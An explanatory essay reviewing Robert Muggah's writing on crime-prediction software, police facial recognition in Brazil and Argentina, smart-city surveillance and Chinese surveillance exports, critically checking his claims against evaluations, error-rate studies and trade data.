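# Robert Muggah on digital authoritarianism and the global spread of AI surveillance

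## Who Robert Muggah is, and his work on crime prediction from 2016 to 2019

Robert Muggah is a political economist who works on cities, crime and digital technology. He co-founded the Igarapé Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Rio de Janeiro, with Ilona Szabó de Carvalho, and is a co-founder and principal of SecDev, a firm that advises on cybersecurity and digital risk. Since 2016 he has helped to build software that forecasts crime. He has also warned, in four main texts written with colleagues between 2019 and 2023, that governments can use such software, along with facial recognition and Chinese-made surveillance systems, in ways that erode privacy and democracy. The biography that accompanies Muggah's *How smart tech helps cities fight terrorism and crime* on the World Economic Forum's website lists advisory work for governments, United Nations agencies, the World Bank,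 Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It also lists work for the consultancy McKinsey, whose estimates of what policing software can achieve he has cited. Instituto Igarapé's *Relatório Anual 2020* (2021) lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google's Jigsaw unit as partners and Uber as a funder. These ties don't show that any of his claims are wrong, but they give readers reason to look for outside evidence when he describes what such products can do. They also complicate any picture of him as simply hostile to the industry or to China.

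Digital authoritarianism, a recurring danger in his later texts, means a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor or control its population. AI surveillance means monitoring people with software that automatically identifies, tracks or scores them, and democracies practise it too. Crime prediction means estimating from past data where crime will occur or who will be involved; it becomes predictive policing when police act on the estimates. Place-based prediction scores locations and times, while person-based prediction scores individuals as likely offenders or victims. A wrong score for a location may waste a patrol or bring residents more police attention than they need, while a wrong score for a person can affect how they are treated in a police interview or in court.

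### CrimeRadar

Muggah entered the field with CrimeRadar, a place-based tool that Igarapé launched in August 2016, during the Rio Olympics. The free website and phone app showed the public how risky each part of metropolitan Rio was likely to be at a given time. According to a case study by Aguirre, Badran and Muggah (2019), *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities*, Igarapé gathered and checked the data; Via Science, an analytics firm, wrote the forecasting algorithms; and Mosaico, a local software company, designed the interface. Other forecasting systems tended to be available only to police departments. In *What happens when we can predict crimes before they happen?*, Muggah called CrimeRadar the world's first such platform for the general public.

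CrimeRadar used more than 14 million crime events going back to 2010, which Rio's state civil police had recorded and the state's Institute for Public Security supplied. Such records can be used for forecasting because crime clusters. Muggah reported that roughly 80% of lethal violence in Rio fell in less than 2% of the city's street blocks, and that recorded crime in some neighbourhoods varied forty-fold within a single week. He traced the mathematics to seismology. An earthquake temporarily raises the chance of further shocks nearby, and a burglary or a fight outside a nightclub can have a similar effect on crime. Models of this kind estimate the crime rate at a place by starting with a background rate, which reflects lasting features such as the nightclub, and adding a temporary increase for each recent crime nearby, which shrinks as the days pass. Muggah offered the comparison as a general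 one and did not give CrimeRadar's equations, though he mentioned that users had asked for more information on how the algorithm worked.

The output looked like a weather forecast. The "future" view was a map coloured from green and yellow for lower risk to orange and red for higher risk, with icons for the time of day and the day of the week. The "past" view showed where crimes had happened in the previous twelve months, by type of offence. To limit the harm that a public crime map can do, the developers showed risk in blocks of 250 square metres rather than at a finer scale. They also removed victims' personal information and unreliable data, including data from areas that public services had long neglected. Removing data from those areas has a drawback, because the people living there may most need a good forecast.

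Muggah presented openness as the app's great virtue. He complained that outsiders could not inspect commercial policing software, described CrimeRadar as open-source, and wrote in *Does Predictive Policing Work?*, a December 2016 opinion article, that its data and methods were public. These claims are hard to reconcile with the later case study, in which he and his co-authors describe Via Science's software architecture as proprietary. By that description, residents could see the crime history and the forecasts but could not inspect the software that turned one into the other.

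There is little evidence that the app did any good. Muggah cited a survey of dozens of users who found it helpful in planning their movements. The case study credits CrimeRadar with a lower crime rate, better deployment of police, more economic activity and lower carbon emissions from patrol cars, but gives no measurements for any of them. These claims are odd for October 2019, because the police version was still in development and by that July the public website carried a notice that its data and predictions were out of date. Instituto Igarapé's Portuguese page for the tool now describes the Rio version as experimental.

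### The police version and its missing trial

In 2018 Igarapé began to develop and pilot a second CrimeRadar with the Military Police of Santa Catarina, the uniformed state force that patrols the streets in that part of southern Brazil. Igarapé's *Artificial intelligence can improve policing* explained that this version was meant to help commanders plan operations and decide where to send officers. A dashboard would show them where crime was concentrated and where their patrols were. Igarapé also promised a "social impact statement" documenting how it had built the algorithm and dealt with the problems in crime data.

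The plan for 2020 was a randomised controlled trial, which assigns an intervention at random so that later differences in crime are unlikely to reflect earlier ones. The trial was to measure crime levels, displacement of crime to other places, police response times and public trust in the police.

No results from this trial have come to light, nor has any confirmation that it took place. Igarapé Institute's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) still listed crime-forecasting platforms among the organisation's projects and described an expansion of its prediction work in South Africa. The report for 2020 does not mention CrimeRadar, and neither does the account of activities in Instituto Igarapé's *Relatório Anual 2021* (2022). The Inter-American Development Bank's *Policiamento em pontos quentes* later announced a study in the state of Paraná as Brazil's first randomised experiment on hot-spot policing,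 which concentrates patrols on small places with a lot of crime. *An Experimental Evaluation of Hot Spot Policing in Brazil* (Fagundes and colleagues, 2023) dates the study's start to 27 March 2023. The bank's claim hints that the trial of forecast-led patrols in Santa Catarina was never completed, since it would have been a similar experiment, though the bank may not have counted it.

The pandemic is an obvious possible cause. Police reluctance is less likely, because the same force had already joined a trial of body-worn cameras in 2018. *De-escalation technology* (Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) describes that trial, which randomly assigned 450 officers. Muggah was also a principal investigator on a study of neighbourhood messaging groups with that force, proposed in *Can Trust Be Built Through Citizen Monitoring of Police Activity?* (Fetzer, Muggah and colleagues). Whatever the reason,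 neither version of CrimeRadar has a public record of reducing crime.

### The case for prediction in "Future Crime"

In July 2019, during the Santa Catarina pilot, Muggah set out his general view of the technology in *Future Crime* (Aguirre, Badran and Muggah, 2019). The paper starts with hot-spot policing, which had been in use for about two decades. He and his co-authors saw good evidence that it works without simply moving crime to nearby areas. They thought prediction software could do the same thing more precisely, because it can process more detailed records faster, produce separate forecasts for each type of crime and time of day, and let a department check the previous day's forecast against what happened. They also hoped it would reduce the influence of officers' prejudices on where they patrol.

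Their clearest number comes from Kent, in south-east England, where police used PredPol, a commercial place-based system. PredPol marked boxes on a map where it expected crime, and 8.5% of crime fell inside them, against 5% for boxes that police analysts drew. If the boxes covered equal areas, the software was 1.7 times as good as the analysts, though it still missed 91.5% of the crime. These figures measure forecasting, and a forecast can prevent crime only if police act on it. Kent Police's own review found that officers visited only a quarter of the boxes on average during a pilot in the north of the county, so it is hard to tell whether the software contributed to the 4% fall in crime that the review reported.

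Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that the wider record is mixed. Their annex collects results from more than a dozen places, and a selection illustrates this.

| Place and tool | Type of evidence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, Louisiana (PILOT) | Randomised trial | No detectable effect on crime |
| Los Angeles (PredPol) | Randomised trial by PredPol's founders | Crime down 7.4% on average |
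| Milan (KeyCrime) | Quasi-random comparison | Robberies down 18% |
| Richmond, Virginia (IBM software) | Police figures, no evaluation | Murders down 32% |
| La Plata, Argentina | Official figures, no evaluation | Crime down 40% in hot spots |

The most impressive falls in crime come from places that did not evaluate the software. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, and a city that buys software after a bad year will often see an improvement anyway. The authors conclude that only statistical evaluations that isolate the software's effect, such as randomised trials, can establish whether it reduces crime. By that standard, the lack of a reported evaluation from Santa Catarina is a serious gap in Muggah's own case.

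### Bad data, COMPAS and the Chicago list

The paper first warns that police records give an incomplete and biased picture of crime. Many crimes are never reported, and the records reflect who trusts the police enough to call and where officers already spend their time. An algorithm that learns from them can repeat their bias while appearing neutral. The paper also warns that place-based software does little for victims of domestic violence, which seldom clusters in particular places.

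Aguirre and colleagues cite two American cases of person-based prediction. One is COMPAS, a risk score that courts use to estimate whether a convicted person will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica examined it in 2016 and found it biased against minorities. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher-risk. The harm comes from this pattern of errors, which a single figure for overall accuracy can hide.

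Chicago's police used a list of people whom an algorithm rated most likely to shoot someone or be shot. Researchers at the Rand Corporation compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Being on the list did not change a person's chance of becoming a victim, but it did raise their chance of being arrested for a shooting. The city's homicide trend did not change. The list was supposed to protect people at risk, but the researchers suggested that some officers had used it for leads when they needed to close a case. *Future Crime* summarizes this finding so briefly that a reader could think the algorithm picked the wrong people. Muggah's 2016 article is clearer that the failure was in the intervention.

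### How a feedback loop works

Place-based prediction can perpetuate past imbalances in patrolling. Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime, but heavier patrolling in the past has left 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B. The police divide ten patrols in proportion to the records, sending six to A and four to B. Each patrol discovers five crimes a week wherever it goes, because crime is equally common in both districts. After one week A has 30 new records and B has 20, bringing the totals to 90 and 60. The split is still 60% to 40%, so the police divide the patrols the same way again. After ten weeks the totals are 360 and 240. The forecasts look sound because patrols keep finding more crime in A, and no one could tell from the totals alone that the districts have the same amount of crime.

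The problem gets worse if there is a small real difference between the areas. If A has 55% of the crime, a patrol finds 5.5 crimes a week there and 4.5 in B. A's crime records grow faster, so it gets more patrols, and its records then grow faster still. Eventually nearly all the patrols go to A, though its share of the crime would justify only 55% of them. Ensign and colleagues described this "runaway" loop in 2017, and Aguirre and colleagues take it from their work.

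Calls from the public dampen this effect, because people report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby. If residents report 22 burglaries a week in A and 18 in B, matching the true split, A's share of the patrols settles at about 61% instead of nearly all of them. It stays above A's true 55% share of burglaries because the totals also include burglaries discovered by police, which partly reflect where they have already patrolled.

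The paper's most practical advice is therefore that police should label every incident as either reported by a citizen or discovered by an officer on patrol. A force could then see, as it can't from the totals alone, that the public reported 22 crimes in one district and 18 in the other. It could plan using those figures or give less weight to the incidents officers discovered.

Labels alone don't solve the problem. Offences such as drug dealing rarely prompt a call, so forecasting them depends on what police discover themselves. Residents who distrust the police also report less. If people in neighbourhood B call half as often as people in neighbourhood A, then A looks twice as dangerous even when crime is equal. Aguirre and colleagues therefore also want departments to ensure that people in every neighbourhood trust and use the emergency line, which is much harder than labelling records.

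### Five requirements for police

The authors planned to use the software licence to make their cautions binding. Any police force that wanted CrimeRadar would have to meet five requirements they took from FAT/ML, a group of researchers and practitioners concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.

- Recourse: the force must offer a visible route for complaints about harm from the forecasts and give one person inside the force the duty of putting things right.
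- Explainability: officers must be able to tell a resident, in plain language, why the software marked a street and what data it used.
- Accuracy: the force must record where its data are wrong or uncertain, for instance because addresses are missing or victims stay silent, and work out the worst that could follow.
- Fairness: it must check that the forecasts do not bring unjust treatment to some demographic groups, which in practice means knowing whom patrols stop as well as where they go.
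- Auditability: outsiders must be able to examine and criticise the algorithm, with the documentation, technical access and legal permission to do so.

The list of duties is sensible, but it sets no threshold at which a forecast counts as unfair or too inaccurate to use. The duties are also divided awkwardly. On its English page for CrimeRadar, Igarapé Institute makes the police department responsible for everything except auditability, which it keeps for itself. Police would have to explain and check an algorithm they did not write, while its developer controlled outsiders' access to it. This is weaker than what Muggah had asked for in 2016, which was independent audits of both algorithms and data, with protection for whistle-blowers.

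Several of the American programmes in the paper's annex ended soon after it appeared. Chicago's police retired their list in 2019, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, an early customer of the company, banned predictive policing the same year. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime, and it does not cover forecasts about locations. A European force could therefore still use a tool like CrimeRadar, but not a list like Chicago's if the scores rested on profiling alone.

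## Police facial recognition in Brazil and Latin America, from 2020

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to find or confirm an identity. In about February 2020, Muggah and Pedro Augusto Pereira, a senior researcher at Igarapé, wrote about its use by police in *Brazil's Risky Bet on Tech to Fight Crime*, an article for the magazine Americas Quarterly.

The article opens with Wilson Witzel, who won the governorship of Rio de Janeiro in 2018 after promising to "slaughter" criminals. Before taking office, he went to Israel to look at drones armed with sniper rifles. He promised 30,000 new cameras, but the programme had not started when the article appeared. He also equipped some officers with body cameras connected to facial recognition. Rio's police reportedly killed 1,810 people in 2019, 18% more than the year before and the most since records began. A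 false match, in which the software mistakes one person for another, is more dangerous where police are so quick to shoot.

Muggah and Pereira counted at least five Brazilian state police forces that ran facial recognition pilots in 2019, and linked the pilots to at least 151 arrests. In Argentina, Buenos Aires was adding the software to its existing cameras, and Córdoba and Mendoza were following. Municipalities in Lima were expanding its use with little publicity. The Mexican state of Coahuila planned to combine it with 1,100 new cameras.

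The authors thought such tools could make policing more effective and save money under certain conditions. Developers would have to test their algorithms for discrimination by race, income, gender and age. Police would need training and legal limits, outsiders would need a way to audit the software, and independent specialists would have to measure the results. The authors called data protection and measurement "not optional extras, but fundamental to their success". They wanted a public debate before any rollout but did not call for a ban. They thought the technology was unlikely to succeed where residents reject it, as in San Francisco. Most of the conditions resemble the five requirements for CrimeRadar and have the same weakness, because the article names no regulator to enforce them.

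### How live facial recognition works

Software finds each face in a video frame and crops it. A neural network converts the face into a template, a list of numbers designed so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The system compares this template with the template of every person on a watchlist, such as a list of people with outstanding arrest warrants, and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the system sends an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person.

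The US standards institute, NIST, calls a match with the wrong person a "false alarm" and a failure to match the right one a "miss". A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

Even a low rate of false matches can produce more false alerts than correct ones, because few passers-by are wanted. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the system recognises 18 of the 20. If it also wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others, it produces about 100 false alerts. Each alert then has only about a 15% chance of being correct, even though the system was right about 99.9% of the people who were not on the list.

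The result depends heavily on the false-alert rate. In a trial that Australian police disclosed in 2026, cameras scanned 1.38 million faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong, according to Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia*. That is about one false alert per 153,000 faces. The table applies this rate and two higher ones to the imaginary crowd.

| False-match rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
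|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 1 in 153,000 (Australian trial) | 18 | fewer than 1 | about 3% |

So false alerts are not necessarily the majority. The table keeps the number of correct alerts at 18 throughout, which is optimistic, because a police force that raises its threshold to avoid false matches will usually miss more wanted people.

Longer lists and more cameras, however, produce more false matches. The software compares each face with every entry on the list, so if the chance of a false match in a single comparison is one in ten million, a list of 10,000 people raises it to about one in 1,000 for each passer-by. If 40,000 cameras each captured 1,000 faces a day, even the Australian rate would produce about 260 false alerts daily.

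### Error rates by race and sex

Muggah and Pereira warn that facial recognition has an error rate of 34.7% for black women and 0.8% for white men, and credit the finding to Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT. The figures are real, but they come from a 2018 test of software that guesses whether a face is male or female, not software that identifies people. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs on 1,270 images of government officials from three Nordic and three African countries, as *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) recounts, and all three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. The 34.7% is the highest error rate any program had for that group, and the 0.8% is the highest for lighter-skinned men.

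The study shows that a commercial product can fail one group far more often than another, which is a good reason to demand separate results for each group. But it tested guesses of a person's sex, which a coin toss would get right half the time. Identifying someone is a different task, which requires deciding whether two images show the same person. A program could get a woman's sex wrong in every photograph and still match her photographs to one another, so the study doesn't measure how often a camera in Rio would mistake a black woman for a fugitive. The cause of the unequal error rates is less settled. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) points to training images that overwhelmingly showed lighter-skinned people, while Muthukumar and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that skin type alone had little effect on the guesses.

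Tests of identification have also found large gaps in error rates between demographic groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, examined the software that UK police use to search stored photographs. It measured how often searches for people not in the database returned a false match. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database. The rate for black women was 9.9%, roughly 250 times the rate for white people, while the rate for black men was 0.4%.

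Those numbers come from one product at one setting. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were running version 5.5 when version 5.9 was available. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says showed no statistically significant bias in tests. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that when the laboratory tested the live system of London's Metropolitan Police in 2023, false matches became more common at lower thresholds and affected more black people than white or Asian people.

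Neither the 34.7% nor the British figures can therefore replace local tests in Brazil. If a police force published the name, version and threshold of its software, outsiders could at least look for existing results, such as those in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which compares algorithms' errors by age, sex and race.

### What McKinsey estimated

As evidence that the technology works, Muggah and Pereira's article cites a McKinsey study for the claim that "certain data-driven tools" can cut crime by as much as 40% and deaths by up to 10%. Seven months earlier, in *Future Crime*, Aguirre and colleagues had cited McKinsey's work for the much smaller claim that predictive policing could cut crime by 9.7% to 11.1% and deaths by 2.9% to 5%.

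The two sets of figures are compatible. McKinsey's 2018 report on smart cities estimates that crime could fall by 30% to 40% if a city makes full use of a range of technologies, including gunshot sensors, real-time crime maps and prediction. The lower figures are for prediction alone. Neither set measures the effect of facial recognition on crime, but the Americas Quarterly article is mostly about facial recognition and crime prediction, so a reader could easily think that those two tools might deliver the 40%. The article also goes too far when it says that McKinsey "determined" the effect, because both sets are estimates of what cities could achieve.

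### The spread since 2020

Brazilian police adopted facial recognition quickly. A 2019 survey found it in 37 cities, often on public transport, according to Informe Manaus' *Tecnologias de reconhecimento facial são usadas em 37 cidades no país*. O Panóptico, a monitoring project at the Rio research centre CESeC, has kept count since then. By May 2024 it had found more than 200 municipal projects, with 74 million people potentially under surveillance, according to ConJur's *Ainda sem regulação, estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial* (2024). In September 2025, Pablo Nunes, who coordinates CESeC, told Congress there were 442 projects covering 87 million people. By July 2026 the count had reached 560 projects in more than 20 states, covering some 99 million people, or over 47% of the population, according to an Economist article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why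 crime will decline in (most of) Brazil* (2026).

These counts overstate police use because they include schools that take attendance by camera. Some of the growth may also come from more thorough counting. But arrests have clearly risen. CESeC now attributes 184 arrests to the technology in 2019, a little above the article's minimum of 151. In 2026 the small state of Espírito Santo alone reported a running total of 810 (Esperandio, *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a polícia a prender dois foragidos na Grande Vitória*, 2026). Maranhão, in the north-east, credited the technology with 105 arrests that year (Jornal Pequeno, *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender 105 pessoas no Maranhão em 2026*, 2026).

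The largest system is Smart Sampa, which the city of São Paulo introduced in 2024. By March 2026 it had 40,000 cameras and had led to the capture of 3,000 fugitives and nearly 4,000 other people caught committing a crime, according to an AFP report in the Malay Mail (2026). A "prisonometer" outside the control centre shows a running total of arrests.

AFP also reviewed the city's transparency reports and found that police had to release more than 8% of the people they arrested as fugitives in the first year. At least 59 were victims of false matches. In December 2025 police held an 80-year-old retiree for hours because the system had confused him with a rapist. Out-of-date warrants caused at least 141 more arrests. A month before the retiree's arrest, armed police entered a mental health centre during a therapy session and handcuffed a patient whose warrant was no longer valid. The software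 may have recognised the right person in such cases, in which case a more accurate algorithm would not have helped. To prevent such arrests, courts and police would have to keep the warrant database up to date, which the city says is the judiciary's job.

More than 90% of the people in the 184 arrests in CESeC's count were black, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*, while Muggah and Pereira put the black share of Brazil's prison population at 64%. The gap could come from false matches, where police put the cameras or who is on the watchlist, and an arrest count can't separate these causes. São Paulo's data are little help because they omit the race of more than half of the people caught through Smart Sampa and then jailed by the courts.

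Evidence of an effect on crime is thinner still. São Paulo reports that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025, but this is a simple before-and-after figure of the kind *Future Crime* warned against. Police research tends to be narrower. *Reconhecimento Facial* (2026), a study written mostly by members of Rio's Military Police, examines how well the technology works for arresting fugitives. A force can arrest many fugitives without reducing crime, particularly if many of them are not dangerous. Almost half of the fugitives caught through Smart Sampa were classed as "other", and nearly all of those owed child support.

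### Gaps in the law and rulings by the courts

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, does not apply when the state processes personal data solely for public security or criminal investigation. It leaves those uses to separate legislation, which is supposed to require measures to be proportionate and strictly necessary. ConJur found in May 2024 that states were arresting hundreds of people using facial recognition and still had no such rules. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey by the research centre CESeC and the federal public defenders (DPU), traces the consolidation of police use to a 2019 federal ordinance that opened public-security funds to these systems.

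Despite the exemption, the LGPD restricts what private companies may do with public-security data. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*, a submission on Brazil's AI bill, argues that current contracts break the law by leaving sensitive biometric data with contractors. Ramiro and Cruz (2023), in *The grey-zones of public-private surveillance*, found that these public-private partnerships often lack transparency, which supports Muggah and Pereira's complaint that few companies explain how their products work.

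The National Human Rights Council (CNDH), a federal body, tried to fill part of the gap in 2025 with *Resolução 17*, which sets rules on security, audit records and supervision for facial recognition in public spaces. In October 2026 the news site UOL revealed that 181 Smart Sampa usernames and passwords had been exposed in a public online repository for about 11 months. Anyone who found them could watch more than 58,000 cameras, including some in nurseries and hospitals, look up people's names and tax numbers, and enter data into the system. *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa* (Crobelatti, 2026) reported that the council had asked prosecutors to seek the system's suspension. The council complained that the system lacked two-step login, that shared passwords made it impossible to tell who had used it, and that journalists had discovered the breach before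 the city's own controls detected it. São Paulo's police had opened an inquiry by 13 November, according to *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

Brazilian courts have done little to slow Smart Sampa. A judge halted its tender in May 2023 over the risk of racial discrimination, but an appeals court lifted the order within days.

Courts in Buenos Aires went further. The city began comparing faces on its cameras with a national list of fugitives in 2019, and that year police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days because the list wrongly linked his identity number to another man's robbery. As with São Paulo's old warrants, the mistake was in the records. O.D.I.A., an Argentine digital-rights group, sued. One judge suspended the system in April 2022, and that September another, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had introduced it unconstitutionally,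 without the oversight that local law required. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. The city could bring the system back if it put the missing controls in place, since the courts had not banned facial recognition itself. This outcome is close to Muggah's position, although a court imposed it after the system had been in use for three years.

### Whether to regulate or ban it

The police's best argument is that the fugitives on a watchlist are people a judge has already ordered them to arrest. The software finds these people rather than trying to predict who will commit a crime. Cameras also help locate missing people and stolen vehicles. Orlando Morando, São Paulo's municipal security secretary, told AFP that the fugitives caught so far "could fill seven prisons". He denied that the system was prejudiced and said that no one had stayed in prison by mistake. Some residents are enthusiastic,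 including a retiree who told AFP approvingly that the system recalled George Orwell's *1984*.

Morando's answer on mistakes is weak, because an armed arrest and hours in custody harm people even if they are then released. The point about warrants is stronger, and critics who discuss only false matches don't answer it.

Latin American digital-rights groups argue that the technology would be dangerous even if it were accurate. Morando, the secretary, gave them an example when he showed AFP how Smart Sampa works. He uploaded a photograph of himself, and within seconds the screen showed images of him in various places around the city. He was not a fugitive, and the same search would work on a journalist or a political opponent. For 11 months, people outside the government could have used the system too.

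Campaigners have sought a ban for years. Fifty organisations signed a letter in 2023 that criticised facial recognition for worsening racist practices, as Brasil de Fato (2023) reported. CESeC and allied groups, including Coding Rights and the consumer institute IDEC, also worked together on bills against the technology. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that Brazil already has one of the world's largest and fastest-growing prison populations but is no safer, and that facial recognition continues the same policy. Campaigners also object to the cost. Transparência Brasil reports that Bahia has spent 600 million reais on its system since 2019, which O Panóptico estimates could have paid for 1,500 ambulances and 300 emergency care units, among other things.

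Muggah and Pereira agree with the campaigners that the tools can be biased and invasive, and differ mainly in expecting that testing, audits and law can control the risks. Some of the harm in São Paulo supports their view, since better records would prevent arrests on expired warrants, a higher threshold would reduce false matches, and ordinary password security would have prevented the breach. The case for regulation is less convincing when it comes to the power to follow anyone across a city. A law can require a warrant for such searches, but it works only if someone outside the police checks the search records, and the council found that Smart Sampa's shared logins had made those records unreliable.

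The timing also supports the campaigners' case. Muggah and Pereira wanted debate, testing and safeguards to accompany the technology from the start. São Paulo instead plans to expand its network to 100,000 cameras by 2028, although no independent study has shown that the system reduces crime and the city cannot say how its errors vary by race. By the article's standards, Smart Sampa should not be operating in its present form. Muggah and Pereira did not say whether a city that has already installed such a system should switch it off until it meets their conditions.

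## Smart cities and Chinese surveillance exports, from 2021

Muggah was already worried about Chinese surveillance exports while he was working on CrimeRadar for the police. In *Future Crime* (2019), Aguirre and colleagues described how authorities in the Chinese city of Chongqing were testing facial recognition on street-camera footage to track suspects and predict crime. They wrote that China was eager to spread this technology to foreign governments. Members of Brazil's newly elected government had visited to learn about it and were considering it for Brazil's own cameras. The short passage names no contract. In 2021, Muggah made exports part of a larger argument about smart cities, which use networked sensors and data to run their services.

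### The argument of the Foreign Policy article

In *‘Smart’ cities are surveilled cities* (Foreign Policy, 2021), Muggah and Greg Walton, a fellow at Muggah's firm SecDev, argued that "smart" was increasingly a euphemism for surveillance. They write that the sensors that run streetlights, parking and traffic can also help to detect crime, and that a city that combines them with cameras and payment records can track its residents as well as serve them. Residents have little choice about this. The Belfer Center's *What’s So Dangerous About Smart Cities Anyway* points out that nobody can individually opt out of their neighbourhood.

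Muggah and Walton's main example is Shanghai, where Alibaba's City Brain system oversaw more than 1,100 facial recognition cameras. Satellites, drones and fixed cameras captured over 20 million images a day, and the authorities could trace residents' bus, metro and credit cards in real time. Muggah and Walton give exports two sentences, saying that Chinese firms were selling surveillance technology in Latin America, Africa and other parts of Asia, and so helping to enable "what some critics call digital authoritarianism". They name no buyer, so the claim depends on outside evidence.

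They treated surveillance as an American problem as well as a Chinese one. American police forces and companies had been installing such tools since the 1990s, and the pace increased sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2019 San Francisco became the first major US city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition, and 13 other cities followed within two years, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. Campaigners still counted more than 2,700 cameras in San Francisco, and they sued the city for using private cameras to watch protests in defiance of its new law. The syndicated copy in The Business Standard dates the lawsuit to 2000, which must be a misprint for 2020.

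The authors thought American support for facial recognition was declining, but that looks less certain now. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, then let its police use it again in 2022 to investigate violent crimes. Birch and Rodas write in *AI surveillance is already here. Urban governance isn’t* that the federal government put more than $1 billion into security for the 2026 World Cup, including facial recognition cameras in and around stadiums.

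Muggah and Walton then argue that cameras are less dangerous than the huge numbers of devices cities are connecting without basic security. Each device may give an attacker a way in. Hundreds of cities had already reported digital disruptions to websites, emergency call centres, health systems or utilities. They add that people who lose trust in connected services may stop using them, which defeats the purpose of a smart city.

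The ranking is hard to justify, because the article does not measure the harm from either danger. An attack on a water system can hurt more people in a day than a camera network does. But a government can use cameras against its opponents for years, and the police who would investigate a hacker work for that government. The two dangers overlap, as the leak of São Paulo's Smart Sampa passwords showed. The authors also had a professional interest in the subject, since SecDev advises clients on digital risk.

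### Checking the figures

The article reports that cities in "at least 56 countries" had deployed AI surveillance. Olvera (2024), in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, traces the number to the 2019 AI Global Surveillance Index, which Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The figure was two years old when Muggah and Walton used it, and it covers only smart-city and safe-city systems. Feldstein found AI surveillance of some kind in 75 of the 176 countries he examined, but he did not separate lawful uses from abusive ones.

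The claim that China has 18 of the 20 most surveilled cities matches a 2020 ranking by the technology website Comparitech, which put London third. The ranking compared cities by the number of cameras per thousand residents, whether or not the cameras had AI, so it can't show which cities identify people automatically.

The article also lists Axis, Dahua, Hikvision, Huawei and ZTE as leading "Chinese and US-based companies". Axis is Swedish and the other four are Chinese, so none is American. The description also omits Europe, which is a large supplier.

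Its forecast of more than 75 billion connected devices by 2025 was far too high. The research firm IoT Analytics put the number at about 21 billion at the end of that year, and adding phones and computers would not close the gap. That many devices can still create a serious security problem for cities, but the problem has grown much more slowly than forecast.

### Who buys surveillance technology from China

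The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made an early attempt to measure the exports. Its *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* counted 73 agreements in 52 countries up to September 2019 for Huawei's safe cities, the packages of cameras, analytics and command centres that the company sells to governments for public security. The count includes memoranda of understanding and deals with private companies, so some agreements may never have produced a working system.

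Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed the countries behind 71% of these agreements as "partly free" or "not free", compared with about 55% of all countries in its 2018 ratings. Nearly all the difference came from "partly free" countries, which had 44% of the agreements and made up 30% of countries. "Not free" countries had 27% of the agreements and made up 25% of countries. Huawei's typical customer was a middle-income country with flawed institutions rather than a dictatorship, and CSIS found that a country's income predicted a purchase about as well as its level of freedom did.

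*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The economists started with the sources behind Feldstein's index, then searched company websites, news reports and a financial database for more deals. Software extracted the exporter, importer and year, and research assistants checked each entry. The economists found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had 250 deals and the United States 215. China also had the most smart-city deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

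China's lead in the number of deals is modest. To see whether it was unusual, Beraja and colleagues compared it with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they found that China was no more likely than other exporters to sell those technologies to a given country. Its relative likelihood of selling surveillance AI was 47 percentage points higher than for those technologies. Its surveillance AI sales also tilted towards autocracies and weak democracies by 22 points relative to its other technology exports, while American sales showed no such tilt.

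The averages per importing country, for the 100 largest economies, give a more complicated picture.

| Average surveillance AI deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies, which tend to be richer, signed more than twice as many deals as weak democracies and autocracies. The latter favoured China, but Chinese companies accounted for only about a quarter of their deals, so a policy aimed only at those companies would not affect most of the trade.

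The economists also found that in weak democracies and autocracies, a year with one standard deviation more unrest than usual raised the likelihood of a Chinese surveillance deal that same year by about 7 percentage points. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did imports from the United States. This is the best evidence that some governments buy Chinese systems to control their opponents, but it is not conclusive. The estimate has a standard error of about 4 points and misses the usual test of statistical significance. When the economists allow for a separate trend in each country, the estimate rises to about 9 points and is right at the threshold.

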